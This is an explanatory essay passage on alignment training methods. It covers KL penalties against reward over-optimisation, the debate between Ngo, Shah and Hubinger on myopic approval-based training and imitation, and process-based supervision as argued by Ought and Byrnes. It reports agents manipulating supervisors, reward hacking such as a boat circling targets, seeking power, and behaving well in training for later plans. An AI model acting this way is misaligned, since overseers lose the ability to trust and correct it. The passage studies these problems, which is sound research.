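Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty for departing from the starting policy worked much like stopping training early. It kept the agent from moving too far from that policy but didn't improve true quality at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable model did not over-optimise sooner. But Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to manipulate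 the reward model deliberately, and that their results may not hold for models that can.

How far the agent should move depends on how much the supervisor has told it. Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on this in a simplified model, where the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. In this model, M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the limit no longer rises with K, so moving further from the starting policy has no guaranteed benefit.

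To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to select or reweight responses from a fixed language model. The best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. By that rule alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. Growth in proportion to log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root itself is weaker. The pattern also held when noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

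These experiments used no human judges, rated whole responses instead of an agent's steps, and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. They are still evidence against lowering β to restore the supervisor's control. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted departure from the starting policy grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. An agent that moves much further is no longer following the supervisor, who said too little to guide it that far. Its behaviour increasingly depends on chance features of the reward model, which the supervisor did not choose any more than they chose the behaviour of the starting policy.

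### The dispute over small errors

Ngo and Shah's 2020 discussion, the source of the email example, was mainly about whether myopic training makes an agent safer. Ngo argued that such training doesn't necessarily make the agent think short-sightedly. Shah agreed, and the equivalence between approval and reward supports their view. So a supervisor who rates steps one at a time can't assume that the agent also considers them one at a time.

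Ngo also argued that myopic training doesn't prevent the agent from manipulating its supervisor. To approve the first step of a long plan, the supervisor has to predict the later ones. A detailed prediction may contain the material that would manipulate them, as with the book that turns out to be propaganda. Without enough detail, they can't reward plans that depend on it, and the agent will be less capable. Ngo doubted that a forecast could be too vague to reproduce manipulation but still good enough to judge honest work, because engineering usually depends more on details than persuasion does. For example, someone supervising an agent that builds a rocket has to know which nuts and bolts it will need months later.

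This argument is strongest when the supervisor forecasts by imagining or simulating what the agent will write. A supervisor who predicts a discount because six in ten similar emails led to one hasn't read anything persuasive to make the forecast. But that forecast could have the same problem as the warehouse credits, where the record was misleading.

Shah defended myopic training on other grounds. He thought small errors in a reward function can give an agent an incentive to cause a catastrophe, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was a racing boat that kept circling through the same targets. Giving points for hitting targets had seemed reasonable, but a person approving each action would not have approved of going in circles.

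In the three-state walk, an error of 0.9 led to endless looping when training added up the ratings, but changed nothing under myopic training. Shah's claim holds in that example only because each rating was wrong by less than the gap between the two actions.

Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the agent gets more reward for collecting more berries, it has an incentive to acquire power, which would help it do so. But a supervisor who approves of whatever they expect to produce more berries will also approve of acquiring power, if they forecast correctly. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo pointed out that a supervisor who gives rewards could also penalise the attempt, if they noticed it.

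Shah thought the difference was that people are better at giving approval than rewards, and he cited the COACH research. The experiments in which people trained a virtual dog partly support him, since participants judged each step against what they expected of the dog, and training couldn't safely add up their ratings. Ngo replied that in such experiments the trainer already knows what the agent should do. He expected that when an agent finds a new strategy, supervisors would fall back on predicting outcomes and judging those.

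Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, supported Shah's side by arguing that a dangerous plan is unlikely to get high approval, because many partly independent judgments would have to add up to that plan. Ngo denied that the judgments were independent, because the supervisor bases them all on the same expectations. If the supervisor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving any one step of a bad plan, the chance of wrongly approving five in a row is 1 in 100,000 when the mistakes are independent, but still 10% when all five ratings depend on one false belief about the supplier.

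Another participant suggested that independent errors in the overseer's answers would be fine, but an error that spreads, such as a wrong conclusion about human values that affects many later answers, would not. The MONA experiments fit this distinction. A longer horizon made up for random errors in the forecasts, but the agent learned the hack when all its approval came from the same flawed measure of success.

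So Shah is probably right about scattered mistakes, and Ngo about shared ones. Shah also limited his claim to overseers who are more capable than the agent, perhaps with AI help. When the agent is more capable, he didn't expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary training, if at all.

### Imitation instead of approval

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who also took part in the discussion, defended a form of training in which nobody rates the agent's action. Without seeing the agent's answer, an overseer works out what they would do, and training moves the agent's answer closer to theirs. The agent gains nothing by writing an email that flatters the overseer unless the overseer would have written the same email.

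The overseer he had in mind is HCH, an idealised person who can ask questions of copies of themselves, and those copies can consult further copies. HCH may think hard about long-term consequences when it chooses its own actions, but it never has to evaluate the consequences of the agent's actions. Hubinger considered this an exception to Ngo's argument about manipulation. Ngo accepted the point but doubted that imitation could compete with other training methods.

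Imitation would also treat indifference differently. Suppose a supervisor who can't choose between sending and holding an email tosses a coin. An agent that learns to imitate them perfectly sends half its emails, even if its starting policy sent only 20%. Under approval with a penalty, it would have kept sending 20%. To get this extra control, the supervisor has to do the task themselves often enough for the agent to learn from it, and the agent learns their mistakes along with their good judgment.

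Even an agent that closely imitates HCH may not be trying to match it. Ngo asked what would make training produce an agent that tries to match HCH instead of one that pursues the same goal as HCH. In training, both might choose the same actions. Hubinger thought the difference mattered a great deal, because he hoped that an agent concerned only with its present answer would have no reason to behave well in training to further a later plan. He did not claim that myopic training guarantees such an agent, and Ngo and Shah doubted that it would usually produce one.

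### Control over the steps

Another reply to the objection is that a supervisor who decides which steps are acceptable already has a good deal of control, even if they say nothing about outcomes. *The spectrum* (2022) makes the most developed case for this. It was published by Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, and it distinguishes systems by what people supervise. It defines process-based systems as having "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". In outcome-based systems, people supervise only the final results, and training adjusts all the parts together to improve those results.

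People often trust a process without seeing its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, though nobody had deployed a telescope like it before. Ought sees two advantages in supervising AI this way. It works for tasks such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, where outcomes arrive too late to train on. It also removes the incentive to game the measure of success, because training doesn't use one.

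For the email agent, such a process might be to check the contract, confirm the delivery date, draft a civil request and ask before threatening to cancel. A supervisor can rate each step without predicting whether the supplier will grant a discount. The supervisor would then have a lot of influence over how the agent behaves while seeking the discount, though none over how often it succeeds.

Ought admits that this position is hard to maintain. A developer can almost always improve a given measure of success by training the whole system on it, but the parts gradually lose the meaning that let people check them. In vision and language processing, systems trained this way have replaced more structured ones. If the supervisor doesn't rate outcomes, somebody else may be tempted to add an outcome reward, which would determine everything the step ratings left open.

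Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, doubts that supervising steps gives as much control as it seems to. He examines a version in which the AI thinks in isolation, proposes a step, and sometimes undergoes an audit before anyone carries the step out. Training adjusts only what the AI has done since its previous step. The supervisor sees an orderly list of steps, but each one results from thinking that nobody has inspected and that might take hours, so Byrnes calls the word "process" almost a shell game.

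He accepts the narrow claim made for the method. If the AI makes a small, unnoticed grab for power that helps with its task, the method won't reinforce that step for its results. The AI will still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but he considers that much less dangerous.

Byrnes's main complaint is that the agent becomes less capable. He compares it to an employee who believes, while writing every email, that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then judge them on the draft. Such an employee doesn't care whether the email helps the project. Suppose an agent designing an aircraft proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor would have to recognise it among a thousand or a million similar proposals that achieve nothing. He thinks an auditor could do this only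 by redoing much of the project.

If an agent proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure about a rule, the auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. The auditor can reward only requests for information that seem likely to help.

In this form of the control objection, the auditor rates a million proposals equally, so the right one has no advantage. But equal ratings also leave the proposals in the proportions that the starting policy gave them. If a pretrained model already asks the right question one time in three, an auditor who can't distinguish it from the alternatives won't improve that habit, but won't train it away either, at least while the penalty keeps the agent near its starting policy. This limitation matters less when the developer needs little improvement over the starting policy. Byrnes expects it to be very serious for advanced AI that learns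 mainly by reinforcement, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to systems built on language models.

Byrnes also has doubts about the agent's goals. An agent that predicts audits well needs expectations about the future, because the auditor's opinion depends partly on the future. He thinks the agent will probably come to prefer some futures to others, and training will strengthen those preferences as long as they help it do well in audits. They might lead it to act very differently in a situation unlike any in training, and by then it would be too late to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the version that Byrnes examines, thinks this is noticeably less likely than harm from rewarding unintended outcomes. More frequent or stronger ratings wouldn't settle their disagreement, because two agents with different goals can propose the same steps throughout training and get the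 same ratings.
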